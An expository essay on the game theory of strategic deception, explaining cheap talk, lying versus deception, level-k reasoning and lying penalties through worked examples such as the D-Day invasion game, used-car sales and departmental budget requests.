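# How to Avoid Being Exploited by a Speaker Who Lies: Judging the Speaker's Depth of Reasoning and Planning Horizon

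## The listener's problem

Strategic deception means giving someone a false belief and profiting from it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats it as a problem for two players. The speaker sends the listener a message about something the speaker knows or plans, and the listener then has to act. When a man tries to sell a woman a used car, he is the speaker and she is the listener.

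Most of what the seller says is cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe as messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. "The gearbox is fine" is cheap talk, but a written warranty is not, because it costs the seller money if the gearbox fails. Farrell and Rabin warn that cheap talk still matters, because the listener acts on it and her action changes payoffs, even though the words themselves do not.

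How much the listener should believe the speaker depends on how closely their interests align. In a zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, one side gains exactly what the other loses. In a mixed-motive game, the two sides want partly the same thing. Farrell and Rabin's example is a job applicant who wants the firm to think she is somewhat more capable than she is, but doesn't want a job she cannot do.

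A strategy is a player's complete plan of action. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other side's strategy. Against a goalkeeper who always dives left, for example, the best response is to shoot right. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, as when every driver keeps to the right because all the other drivers do. The safe value is the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the other side does. In rock-paper-scissors it is zero, since a player who picks at random averages zero against any opponent. Exploitation is how much less a listener gets than she could have guaranteed herself by ignoring the speaker.

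### Lying and deceiving

A listener who treats "lie" and "deceive" as near synonyms, as everyday speech does, will guard against the wrong thing. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie without reference to the listener. A message's accepted meaning is a set of possible states of the world, and the message is a lie if the speaker believes the true state is outside that set. "The car is under ten years old" is true of a nine-year-old car, though it isn't what Sobel calls the whole truth, which would give the exact age.

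Deception, unlike lying, is defined by its effect on the listener's beliefs. A speaker deceives when he sends a message that leaves her beliefs further from the truth than some other message he could have sent. In Sobel's definition, her beliefs are further from the truth if they are a weighted average of the beliefs she would have held after the better message and some belief that gives the truth zero probability. With only two possible states, this means she thinks the truth is less likely than she would have thought after the other message. To deceive on purpose, a speaker therefore needs some model of how the listener will interpret his message, which he doesn't need in order to lie.

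Lying and deception can each occur without the other. A referee who describes good candidates as "excellent" and average ones as "good" lies in each letter, but he deceives nobody if the reader knows his habit and marks every letter down one grade. Sobel calls such discounted exaggeration puffery. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) illustrates the reverse case with an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. General Cao Cao, fleeing after a defeat, must choose between an easy main road and the rough Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there, which truthfully signal that soldiers are present. Cao Cao expects a trick, concludes that the soldiers must be somewhere else, and rides into the ambush. A less sophisticated reasoner would have taken the fires at face value and escaped along the main road.

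Under Sobel's definitions, a listener who ignores all messages cannot be deceived, since no message changes her beliefs, but she can be worse off than one who listens and is sometimes deceived. Suppose 50 of every 100 used cars are sound, and a buyer gains 100 from a sound car and loses 100 on a faulty one. All the owners of sound cars say "sound", as do half the owners of faulty cars, while the other half admit the fault. A buyer who hears "sound" should put the chance that it is true at 50 in 75, or two thirds. That estimate is right on average, yet each of the 25 lying sellers deceives her in Sobel's sense, because she would have believed the truth if he had admitted the fault. If she buys whenever she hears "sound", she makes 50 good purchases and 25 bad ones, for an average gain of 25 per car on offer. If she ignored the sellers, she would average zero, whether she bought every car or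 none.

If 60 of the 100 cars are faulty and every seller says "sound", the sellers exploit the same trusting buyer, because she loses 20 per car while a buyer who ignored them would buy nothing and lose nothing. Sobel considers measuring deception against the listener's beliefs before any message, but he rejects this for his purposes and prefers to compare each message with the others the speaker could have sent. For a listener looking after her own interests, the comparison with her prior beliefs is more useful, because she can always ignore the speaker.

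### The invasion game

The running example comes from an earlier article of Crawford's, *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), which starts from the Allied landing in France in 1944. An attacker can land at Calais or at Normandy, and a defender can guard only one of them. Calais is the better prize. An attacker who finds it undefended gets *a*, a number above 1; an undefended Normandy is worth 1; a landing at the guarded place is worth nothing. Whatever the attacker gets, the defender loses. These are the attacker's payoffs:

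| | Defender guards Calais | Defender guards Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker lands at Calais | 0 | *a* |
| Attacker lands at Normandy | 1 | 0 |

Without talk, neither side should be predictable. If the attacker always chose Calais, the defender would always guard it, so the attacker would switch to Normandy, the defender would follow, and the cycle would repeat. In equilibrium both must randomise, and it remains only to find the probabilities.

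Let *p* be the probability that the attacker lands at Calais. A defender who guards Calais loses 1 if the landing comes at Normandy, so his average loss is 1 − *p*. A defender who guards Normandy loses *a* if the landing comes at Calais, so his average loss is *ap*. A competent defender will choose the smaller average loss, so the attacker wants to make that smaller loss as large as possible. As *p* rises, 1 − *p* falls and *ap* rises, so the attacker does best when the two are equal. Setting 1 − *p* = *ap* gives *p* = 1/(1+*a*).

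The defender's odds follow in the same way. Let *q* be the probability that he guards Normandy. The attacker then gains *aq* on average by landing at Calais and 1 − *q* by landing at Normandy. The defender wants to minimize the larger of these, so he again makes them equal by choosing *q* = 1/(1+*a*). When both sides play these odds, the attacker's average gain is *a*/(1+*a*), which is the value of the game.

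When *a* = 1.5, the attacker lands at Calais with probability 0.4, the defender guards Normandy with probability 0.4, and the attacker gains 0.6 on average. The attacker goes to Calais, the better beach, less than half the time because the defender guards it more than half the time. The defender's safe value is a loss of 0.6. If he guards Normandy at random with probability 0.4, both beaches earn the attacker 0.6 on average, so even a clever attacker cannot do better.

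### Why the defender should ignore the announcement

Suppose the attacker announces a landing place before he sails. The announcement is cheap talk, meaning that it doesn't directly affect his payoff and he can still land at either beach.

Suppose the word "Calais" were informative, so that attackers who say it land there with a probability other than 0.4. If 60 per cent of them land there, the defender should guard Calais, and he loses only 0.4 on average, from the landings at Normandy. If 20 per cent do, because most are lying, he should guard Normandy, and he loses 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 on average. His average loss is below 0.6 for every probability except 0.4. An attacker therefore helps the defender if his announcements lean towards either truth or falsehood. The attacker can keep the average loss at 0.6 by making his announcement independent of his plan, and in equilibrium he does so. The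 defender knows this, so he has no reason to listen. Game theorists call such talk babbling.

In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) states this result for all zero-sum games of cheap talk: every equilibrium gives both sides the payoffs they would get from babbling. He cautions that the two sides' payoffs must be exactly opposed. The result need not hold if they only rank the outcomes in opposite orders and the amounts at stake differ.

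A defender who listens can be exploited whether he always believes the attacker or always disbelieves him, because either way the attacker's message determines where he defends. If he always guards the place the attacker names, the attacker says "Normandy", lands at Calais and gains 1.5, which is 0.9 more than the defender needed to lose. If he always guards the other place, the attacker says "Calais", lands there and gains the same 1.5.

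But the safe mix gains nothing from a foolish opponent's mistakes. If an attacker always lands where he says he will, he still takes 0.6 on average from a defender who ignores him, but he would take nothing from one who believed him. A defender who judges how the attacker thinks can therefore do better than the safe mix if he has good grounds for his judgment, but much worse if he doesn't.

### The puzzle, and two ways of being outthought

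Enemies lie to each other constantly, and it often works, although the theory predicts that nobody would bother. In 1944 the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames estuary, the Germans over-defended Calais, and the Allies landed at Normandy. Crawford asks why the Germans let an easily faked message from an enemy sway them. He also asks why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, did not feint at Normandy and land at Calais, the more valuable target.

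The laboratory evidence agrees with the anecdotes. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) in which the speaker saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent the listener a number from 1 to 5. The listener then chose a number, and did best if it matched the true one. In one version, the speaker did best if the listener chose a number two higher than the truth. With a gap that large, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the listener ignores the message and always chooses 3. In the experiment, speakers exaggerated, but their messages still rose with the true number, and listeners followed the messages and chose too high. The game was mixed-motive, so it doesn't directly test the zero-sum result, but it does show people being misled by messages they would ignore in equilibrium.

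In equilibrium, each player responds well to what he expects the other to do, and his expectation is correct. The weak point in the theory is the assumption that expectations are correct. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) notes that this may be too much to assume when players face a situation with little or no precedent and must work out from scratch what the other side will do. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, report that people's first responses to a game often depart from equilibrium in systematic ways, and that models of players who reason only a few steps often predict those responses better. An invasion has little precedent, and Crawford's explanation of the Calais feint assumes players who reason only a few steps.

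One player can outthink another in two ways. The first is to reason more steps about the other's reasoning. The number of steps is a player's level, and a player at any given level chooses the best response to a player one level below. Crawford's example is a dinner at an Oxford college. Professor Gamma wants to catch his colleague Alpha at table and ask for a favourable book review, which Alpha would be too weak to refuse in person. Each will dine once that weekend. Alpha emails that he "hopes" to dine on Sunday, then books for Saturday. If Gamma believes the email, he dines on Sunday without Alpha. If he sees the lie coming, he books for Saturday and gets his review. But if Alpha had foreseen that, he would have told the truth and dined without Gamma on Sunday, the day he prefers. A player does best by being exactly one step ahead, and Cao Cao was caught because he took an extra step of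 suspicion.

The other way is to plan over more rounds. A player's planning horizon is the number of future rounds he considers when making a choice. Suppose a man borrows 20 from a neighbour and repays it, does the same twice more, and then borrows 500 and disappears. The neighbour judged each loan by the man's record, and he had always repaid. The borrower was planning four loans ahead from the start, and he gave up three chances to steal 20 for one chance to steal 500. Crawford mentions a 1985 model of Sobel's with the same pattern, in which a hostile speaker tells the truth until a large enough opportunity to lie comes along. This strategy takes patience but no deep chain of "he thinks that I think", so a listener who has judged a speaker's level correctly can still be exploited if he underestimates the speaker's horizon.

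The listener first works out what the speaker gains if she believes him, and changes that gain where she can. Next she estimates how many steps he reasons and how many rounds ahead he plans, and keeps watching for signs that he does more of either than she estimated. If she cannot trust those estimates, she chooses an action that is safe whatever his strategy. She sets her general level of suspicion by weighing the harm liars would do her against what she loses by turning honest speakers away.

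## Working out what the speaker gains from being believed, and changing it

### When a statement is worth acting on

Suppose acting on a true statement gains the listener G, acting on a lie loses her L, and ignoring the speaker leaves her at zero. If the statement is a lie with probability *p*, acting on it gains her (1 − *p*)G − *p*L on average. That is positive only when *p* is below her break-even point, G/(G+L).

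In the used-car example, 50 of every 100 cars are sound and half the owners of faulty cars claim that theirs are sound, so one "sound" claim in three is a lie. When the buyer gained 100 from a sound car and lost 100 on a faulty one, she could break even with up to half of these claims being lies, so she was right to buy. If a faulty car needs a new engine and costs her 300, her break-even point drops to one quarter and she should walk away, even though the sellers are as honest as before. Buying becomes worthwhile again only if no more than 16 of the 50 owners of faulty cars lie.

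The probability in the rule is the chance that the statement she has heard is false. In this market only a quarter of all owners lie, but a third of those who say "sound" do. If some owners are mistaken about their cars, she should count their statements as false too, because their cars cost her just as much.

The same rule applies in the invasion game. Suppose Calais is worth 1.5 to the attacker and the defender hears "Normandy". Guarding Normandy instead of Calais saves the defender 1 if the announcement is true and loses him 1.5 if it is a lie, so he breaks even when the probability of a lie is 1/2.5, or 0.4. In equilibrium the attacker lands at Calais with exactly that probability, whatever he has announced. A competent attacker therefore keeps the defender at the break-even point, where believing and disbelieving the announcement give the same expected payoff.

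To estimate *p*, the listener can ask whether the speaker would want her to believe the statement even if it were false. A stranger who gives her directions to the station gains nothing by sending her the wrong way. A car seller wants her to buy whether or not the gearbox works, so he will say it works either way unless something deters him.

### How much a biased speaker can credibly say

Many speakers fall between the stranger and the seller. They want the listener to know roughly what is true, but they would like her to err slightly in one direction. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a speaker can credibly say when lying carries no direct penalty. In equilibrium he divides the possible truths into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic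 Information Transmission"*, found errors in the proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

Suppose a head of department tells a finance director how much of a £1 million fund his department needs. Every amount from zero to £1 million is equally likely. She wants to give what the department needs, and her loss is the square of her error. He wants her to give £50,000 more than it needs, and his loss is the square of the gap between that amount and what she gives. His bias *b* is 1/20, measured in millions of pounds.

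The speaker cannot credibly give an exact figure. If the listener believed his figures, he would add £50,000 to the true one. She would learn to subtract £50,000, he would add more to compensate, and his claims would climb until they reached £1 million. Vague statements can remain credible, because exaggerating would then raise her estimate further than he wants.

When she knows only that the need lies between two boundaries, she gives the midpoint. A head whose need is exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or else heads just to one side of it would switch. Because his loss is squared, he is indifferent when the amount he wants is halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundary is *t* and the intervals below and above it have lengths *w* and *v*, the midpoints are *t* − *w*/2 and *t* + *v*/2, and halfway between them is *t* + (*v* − *w*)/4. He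 wants *t* + *b*, so *v* = *w* + 4*b*, and each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*.

With *b* = 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals have lengths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so *w* is 0.133 and the boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467. Four intervals would have to add up to 4*w* + 1.2, which is already more than 1, so he can convey at most three messages:

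| Message | What she should infer | What she should give |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | The need is below £133,000 | £67,000 |
| "A fair amount" | The need is between £133,000 and £467,000 | £300,000 |
| "A lot" | The need is above £467,000 | £733,000 |

A head who needs £100,000 would like to receive £150,000. Saying "a little" gets him £83,000 less than that, and saying "a fair amount" gets him £150,000 more, so he truthfully says "a little". A head who needs the whole million can't prove it, because one who needs £500,000 also says "a lot". More precise language wouldn't help him, since she should treat a request for £912,000 as "a lot" too.

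As the bias grows, fewer intervals fit. *N* intervals fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. In the table below, her typical error is the square root of her average squared error.

| Extra money he wants | Most messages he can convey | Boundaries (£ thousand) | Her typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7 | 23, 86, 189, 331, 514, 737 | £57,000 |
| £50,000 | 3 | 133, 467 | £126,000 |
| £100,000 | 2 | 300 | £176,000 |
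| £200,000 | 2 | 100 | £247,000 |
| £250,000 or more | 1 | none | £289,000 |

In the last row he conveys nothing, and she should give £500,000 whatever he says. The rows show upper limits on how much he can convey. Babbling is always an equilibrium too, and with a bias of £50,000, another equilibrium has only two messages, with the boundary at £400,000.

If talk is this limited, the director could let the head decide for himself. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, compares the two options, following earlier work by Wouter Dessein. A head with a bias of £50,000 would take exactly £50,000 too much, while the director's error when she listens to him is £126,000. In this example, she does better by handing over the decision whenever his bias is small enough for cheap talk to convey anything. But she has to be sure of the bias, because she gives up any chance to correct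 him.

### Making lies expensive

The listener can also change what the speaker gains by lying. The simplest way is to check some of his statements at random and punish the lies she finds. If a lie gains him *g*, she catches it with probability *q*, and the penalty is *F*, he loses on average by lying when *qF* is greater than *g*.

Say a seller makes £600 by passing off a faulty car as sound, and the buyer's mechanic inspects one car in ten. A penalty above £6,000 will deter the seller. If the inspection also cancels the sale, he keeps the £600 only nine times in ten, so a penalty above £5,400 is enough. Larger penalties reduce the number of inspections needed, but only up to what the seller can pay. If the buyer can recover at most £2,000 and the sale stands, the mechanic has to inspect more than three cars in ten, or more than six in ten if he misses half the faults.

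The buyer also has to keep checking after her checks have deterred every lie. The mechanic will then find nothing, so she will be tempted to stop paying him, and sellers who foresee this will start lying again. A contract with the mechanic, signed in advance and known to the sellers, removes the temptation. But she doesn't have to deter every lie. In the market where a faulty car costs her 300, buying is worthwhile if fewer than 17 of the 50 owners of faulty cars lie.

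Kartik considers several lying costs, including penalties after random audits. Falsifying accounts takes a manager time and money, and many people dislike lying even when they lose nothing by it. A speaker who will meet the listener again may also have a reputation to lose, though how much that restrains him depends on how far ahead he plans.

In Kartik's model, lying hurts the speaker, and the harm grows faster than the size of the lie. Suppose the harm to the head of department is *k* times the square of his exaggeration. If *k* is 1/4, exaggerating by £100,000 hurts him a quarter as much as getting £100,000 more or less than he wants.

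Almost every department head still exaggerates how much money his department needs. The finance director expects this and marks his figure down, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. But he can't stop, because if he gave the true figure, she would mark that down too, and his department would get less than it needs.

She is nonetheless much better informed than she was when talk was free. Heads with greater needs now make higher claims, so she can work back from most claims to the exact need. In Kartik's solution for this case, a head who claims *m* really needs

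*m* − (*b*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*km*/*b*)),

where e is about 2.718. With *b* = 1/20 and *k* = 1/4, a claim of £500,000 means a need of £316,000. The amount she should subtract is small for small claims and levels off near *b*/*k*, which here is £200,000. If lying costs him four times as much, it levels off near £50,000, and a claim of £500,000 means a need of £450,000.

This works until the heads' claims reach the £1 million maximum. With *k* = 1/4, everyone who needs more than about £801,000 claims the full million, so she can only give them all about £900,000. Even so, her typical error is £26,000, compared with £126,000 when lying carried no penalty and £50,000 when she let the head decide. Kartik shows that with *k* at 1/4 or more, she does better by listening than by handing over the decision for any bias below £187,500.

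A speaker who fears being taken literally may hold back in much the same way. If the head thinks the director may be credulous, he will hesitate to ask for £1 million when he wants £400,000, because she might give it to him.

### Punishing false statements or punishing misleading ones

A listener who sets penalties has to decide whether to punish lying or deception. According to *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026), the two penalties have opposite effects.

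A job applicant, for example, knows his own ability, but his CV lists grades, degrees and job titles, which depend partly on luck. A literally truthful CV reports those credentials accurately, even where they reflect luck. A lying penalty grows with the gap between the credentials he reports and the ones he has. A deception penalty grows with the gap between what the employer ends up believing about his ability and what he knows about it.

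If the employer raises the lying penalty, the applicant keeps closer to his credentials. He exaggerates less, but his report also reflects more of the luck in those credentials, so she learns less about his ability. If she raises the deception penalty, he corrects for the luck, claiming less than his grades suggest if they overstate his ability and more if they understate it. His report is then a better guide to his ability, so she gives it more weight. This makes exaggeration more rewarding, so he exaggerates more, but she expects the average exaggeration and subtracts it.

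Their equations give the following figures if the applicant knows his ability exactly and ability and luck each have a variance of 1. Her uncertainty about his ability is therefore also 1 before she reads the CV.

| Lying penalty | Deception penalty | Average exaggeration | Uncertainty left after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Adding a deception penalty removes nearly all of her uncertainty but increases exaggeration. Also raising the lying penalty cuts the exaggeration to a fifth and brings back much of the uncertainty.

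She still has reason to keep some penalty for lying. If she shrinks it towards zero while keeping the deception penalty, she learns almost everything the applicant knows, but his exaggeration and the total penalty he bears grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel remark that he would probably refuse to talk if he could. To get nearly full information while keeping his total penalty bearable, they recommend punishing misleading statements heavily and tolerating some literal falsehood. Adding a penalty for statements that are both false and misleading can reduce his total penalty further, because lies that deceive nobody are then treated more leniently.

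Existing law uses both kinds of penalty. The US securities regulator can punish a company for a material misstatement without showing that any investor relied on it, whereas courts typically award damages only if the misstatement caused a loss.

The deception penalty is harder to apply in practice. A court can check a CV against a university's records, but to punish deception it has to establish what the employer believed and what the applicant knew. The benefit also depends on the employer subtracting the usual exaggeration. An employer who takes every CV at face value makes smaller errors in the third row of the table than in the second, so the higher lying penalty is an improvement for her.

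### Treating silence as bad news

Sometimes the speaker has evidence that he can show or withhold but cannot forge. Suppose every used car has an inspection certificate with a score from 1 to 5, and the seller decides whether to show it. Each score is equally common, and the buyer pays more for a higher one.

If buyers assumed that a car without a certificate scored 3, the average, sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show their certificates. The hidden scores would then be 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would do better to show theirs too. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also show theirs. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing their certificates, so buyers should assume that any hidden score is a 1. Kartik traces this unravelling argument to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

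A buyer can apply the same reasoning to vague statements. If a seller says only that his score is "between 3 and 5", she should assume it is 3, since a seller with a 4 or a 5 could have said so. Kartik's extended model also lets speakers lie, with a penalty for lying. It still has an equilibrium in which the listener assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent and takes any vague claim to mean the worst it allows.

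The argument works only if the seller certainly has the certificate and can show it for free. Suppose half the sellers never had their cars inspected, and the buyer cannot tell which half. The silent sellers now include all the uninspected ones, whose cars average 3, and the inspected ones who scored 1 or 2. Their cars are worth about 2.6 on average, so sellers with a 3 still show their certificates, but those with a 2 can hide among the uninspected. The buyer should therefore find out whether the seller has a certificate before she penalises silence. If every car were required to have one, she would not need to check.

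Real listeners are often too lenient towards speakers who withhold information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which speakers chose whether to disclose private information to listeners, and both sides stated what they believed about each other. Speakers disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected listeners to react. Those expectations were accurate on average. Judging by both their actions and their stated beliefs, many listeners were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information.

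The speakers' accuracy makes the result more worrying, because it means they had a fair idea of how much they could get away with hiding. In the certificate example, if buyers treat a silent seller's car as a 2, every seller with a 1 can stay silent and sell it for the price of a 2.

Jin and colleagues found this leniency among listeners who lacked repeated feedback. A buyer who makes one large purchase in ten years gets no such feedback and is probably in the worst position. A dealer who buys every week can record how cars sold without certificates turned out. In other experiments, people also believed cheap talk more than they should, so excessive trust is not limited to silence.

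### When the speaker's interests are hidden or misjudged

These calculations start from the speaker's interests, and the listener may have those wrong. Crawford describes Henry Blodget, a stock analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch during the internet boom. The bank's analysts rated shares from 1, meaning buy, to 5, meaning sell. According to the US regulator's complaint, Blodget gave no internet share a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. He rated the company LifeMinders 2 for the short run and 1 for the long run while the bank was seeking LifeMinders' business. The share price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5. He kept the rating in public but disparaged the shares in an email to fellow analysts. He was later banned from the industry for life and fined millions of dollars.

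The analyst's employer wanted fees from the companies he rated. An investor who thought the analyst's only interest was in being right would have missed this and taken his ratings literally. But the investor could have noticed that the analyst never said "sell", which meant he might be giving bad shares the same ratings as mediocre ones.

The harm from misjudging a speaker's bias depends on the size of the mistake. Suppose the finance director believes the head's bias is £50,000 and responds to his three messages with £67,000, £300,000 and £733,000. If his bias is actually £250,000, he never says "a little" and says "a lot" whenever he needs more than £267,000. She overpays by £118,000 on average, but her typical error of £222,000 is still below the £289,000 she would make by ignoring him. If his bias is £550,000, he says "a lot" every time and she always gives £733,000. Her typical error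 rises to £371,000, so he is exploiting her and she would have done better to ignore him.

Penalties for literal falsehood become more useful when the listener cannot discover the speaker's interests. In an extension of their model, Bertomeu and Cheynel let the speaker's benefit from being believed vary in a way the listener cannot see, so she no longer knows how much exaggeration to subtract. A lying penalty narrows the range of possible exaggeration and can leave her better informed rather than worse.

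Even a director who knows the head's bias and his lying costs can misread him, because the correction in Kartik's model assumes that he expects it. Suppose he needs £316,000, with *k* at 1/4 and a bias of £50,000, but expects her to take him literally. He would like £50,000 more than he needs, but the lying cost leads him to add only £40,000, so he claims £356,000. She assumes he has allowed for her scepticism, subtracts £166,000 and gives him £190,000. His department is £126,000 short because she thought he was reasoning one step further than he was.

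## Estimating how many steps ahead the speaker reasons

To avoid the finance director's mistake, a listener has to know how each extra step of reasoning changes what a speaker says, and then find evidence of how many steps this speaker takes.

### Levels of reasoning about a message

Suppose a speaker hides £100 in one of two boxes and tells the listener which one to open. If the listener finds the money, she keeps it. Otherwise, the speaker keeps it. She can win £50 on average by ignoring him and tossing a coin.

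Level-k models start with players at level 0, who do not reason about the other side. In games without messages, researchers usually assume that these players choose at random. For games with messages, Crawford starts with a speaker who tells the truth and a listener who believes him. He reasons that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, seem to take in its literal meaning before they consider the motive behind it. Players at each higher level choose the best response to players one level below.

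| Level | Player | Expectation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Truthful speaker | None | Names the right box |
| 0 | Believing listener | None | Opens the box he names |
| 1 | Liar | She will believe him | Names the wrong box |
| 2 | Inverting listener | He will lie | Opens the other box |
| 3 | Double-bluffer | She will invert his message | Names the right box |
| 4 | Listener who believes again | He is double-bluffing | Opens the box he names |

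The table omits players who would act the same way one level lower. For example, a level-2 speaker lies just as a level-1 speaker does, because a level-1 listener still believes what she hears. Perhaps few real people play at level 0. It is mainly what higher-level players start by assuming about the other side, and they choose sensibly given what they expect.

The listener wins by being exactly one step ahead of the speaker. Against a liar, the inverting listener wins £100 and the believing listener wins nothing. The level-4 listener reasons further than either but also wins nothing, because she suspects a double bluff and opens the empty box he names. Against a double-bluffer, she wins and the inverting listener loses. Each further round of suspicion reverses the listener's choice, so she loses the £100 if she reasons one round too many or too few.

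Crawford places Cao Cao at level 2 and Kongming at level 3 in the ambush on the Huarong Road, because the novel describes what each of them was thinking. Cao Cao cites military texts that advise a show of force where one is weak, while Kongming cites the opposite tactic of letting strong points look strong. If Cao Cao had reasoned one step further, he would have recognized the double bluff and avoided the ambush.

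A level-k player is certain which level he faces. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, players instead expect a mixture of levels and choose the best response to it. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) uses a version in which the weights follow a Poisson distribution. If the average number of steps is τ, level *n* has weight e^(−τ)τ^*n*/*n*!. With an average of 1.5, about 22 per cent of players take no steps, 33 per cent take one, 25 per cent take two, 13 per cent take three and fewer than 7 per cent take more. Because the high levels have so little weight, considering one more of them hardly changes the best response, and the endless reversals eventually stop.

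The model gives the listener a sensible default only if she has the right average. Oey and colleagues point out that researchers usually pick the average that best fits people's behaviour, without checking separately that it matches the opponents those people meet.

### What a speaker's record can and cannot reveal

Suppose the listener thinks the speaker is a truth-teller with probability 1/2, a liar with probability 1/3, and a double-bluffer with probability 1/6. Truth-tellers and double-bluffers both name the right box, so his statement is true with probability 1/2 + 1/6, or 2/3. She should open the box he names, which wins her £67 on average. If she simply assumed he was a liar, she would open the other box and win £33 on average.

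Suppose he names the right box and she later confirms it. That rules out the liar. The truth-teller was three times as likely as the double-bluffer to begin with and still is, so the chances are now 3/4 and 1/4. No number of further true statements would change these chances, because both kinds of speaker would have made every one of them.

The difference between them matters once the speaker revises what he expects her to do. A double-bluffer tells the truth because he expects her to invert it. If he sees her opening the boxes he names and adapts, he will start to lie. The chance that his next statement is false then jumps from zero to 1/4. With equal stakes, she should still believe him. But if she would lose three times as much by believing a lie as she would gain by believing the truth, 1/4 is her break-even point, and she has no reason to act on his statement despite his perfect record.

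Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, give her some reason to worry about this. They ran an experiment with team decisions to find out why speakers reveal more than theory predicts. When speakers in a strategic setting told the truth, doing so was also the best response to their beliefs about the other side in the vast majority of cases. A truthful record is therefore weak evidence that a speaker would tell the truth when it wasn't in their interest.

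The listener can learn more by comparing what the speaker tells different people. A truth-teller says the same thing to everyone, while an adaptive speaker lies to people he expects to believe him and tells the truth to people he expects to believe the opposite of what he says. She can therefore have a colleague who is known for trusting people play the same game with him.

Suppose an adaptive speaker recognises a trusting listener four times in five, lies when he does, and otherwise tells the truth. A true statement to the colleague is then five times as likely from a truth-teller as from an adaptive speaker, so it raises the odds that the speaker is honest from 3:1 to 15:1. If truth-tellers never make mistakes, a false statement rules them out. If they name the wrong box by mistake once in twenty games, a false statement is still sixteen times as likely from an adaptive speaker, and the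 odds become about 5:1 against honesty.

The comparison works only if the speaker doesn't know that the two listeners are comparing what he tells them. If he knows, he will probably tell both of them the truth. That protects them while the comparison lasts, but they learn nothing about him. He may also tell both the truth if he is waiting for a bigger prize, so listeners can learn little about a patient liar from this test while the stakes are small.

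### When the defender knows only the mix of attackers

A defender awaiting an invasion cannot run such a test, but he may have some idea of how common each kind of attacker is. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford works out how the defender should use that knowledge. In his model, the attacker and the defender are each drawn at random from a population of naive players, whom Crawford calls mortal, and sophisticated ones. Naive attackers are either liars or truth-tellers, and the truth-tellers include double-bluffers. Naive defenders are either believers or inverters. No player can see his opponent's type, but sophisticated players know the payoffs and the share of each type, and they best-respond to the whole population, including each other.

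All the naive attackers land at Calais, whatever they announce. The liar says "Normandy" because he expects the defender to believe him. The double-bluffer says "Calais" because he expects the defender to invert his message. Each thinks he can send the defender to either beach, so he tries to send him to Normandy and lands at Calais, which is worth 1.5 to him, while Normandy is worth 1. Crawford assumes that the plain truth-teller also announces Calais and lands there.

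If every attacker were naive, a sophisticated defender would guard Calais after either message and lose nothing. He could tell from the message whether the attacker was a liar or a truth-teller, but both would attack Calais.

A sophisticated attacker can work this out too. Suppose that a successful landing is worth 1.5 at Calais and 1 at Normandy, and that of every 100 defenders, 50 are believers, 20 are inverters and 30 are sophisticated. If the attacker says "Normandy" and lands at Calais, he beats only the believers and gains 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 on average. If he says "Calais" and lands at Normandy, he beats both the believers and the sophisticated defenders, who guard Calais whatever he says, and gains 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. So he feints at Calais and lands at Normandy, as the Allies did in 1944.

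When believers outnumber inverters, the sophisticated attacker prefers Normandy as long as *a* times the share of believers, plus the share of inverters, is less than 1. In the example the sum is 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.95. If 60 per cent of defenders were believers and 15 per cent were inverters, it would be 1.05, and he would say "Normandy" and land at Calais. Crawford considers such a credulous population less realistic. If *a* is 1.4 and there are three believers for every inverter, believers would have to make up more than 58 per cent of defenders for him to choose Calais. Crawford said in his 2019 lecture that no sensible equilibrium has the sophisticated attacker trying for the better prize, but by this arithmetic that is true only when the sum is below 1.

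The sophisticated defender has to decide whether to keep guarding Calais now that some attackers are going to Normandy. Suppose that of every 100 attackers, 30 are truth-tellers, 50 are liars and 20 are sophisticated. He hears "Normandy" only from the liars, who all attack Calais, so he guards Calais and loses nothing. He hears "Calais" from the 30 truth-tellers, who attack Calais, and the 20 sophisticated attackers, who attack Normandy. Over those 50 invasions, he loses 20 × 1 = 20 if he guards Calais and 30 × 1.5 = 45 if he guards Normandy, so he should guard Calais in this case too.

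| Defender | Loss from truth-tellers | Loss from liars | Loss from sophisticated attackers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Inverter | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ignores messages and plays the safe mix | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The attackers exploit the believers, who would lose less by ignoring every message. The sophisticated defender loses only a third as much as he would with the safe mix.

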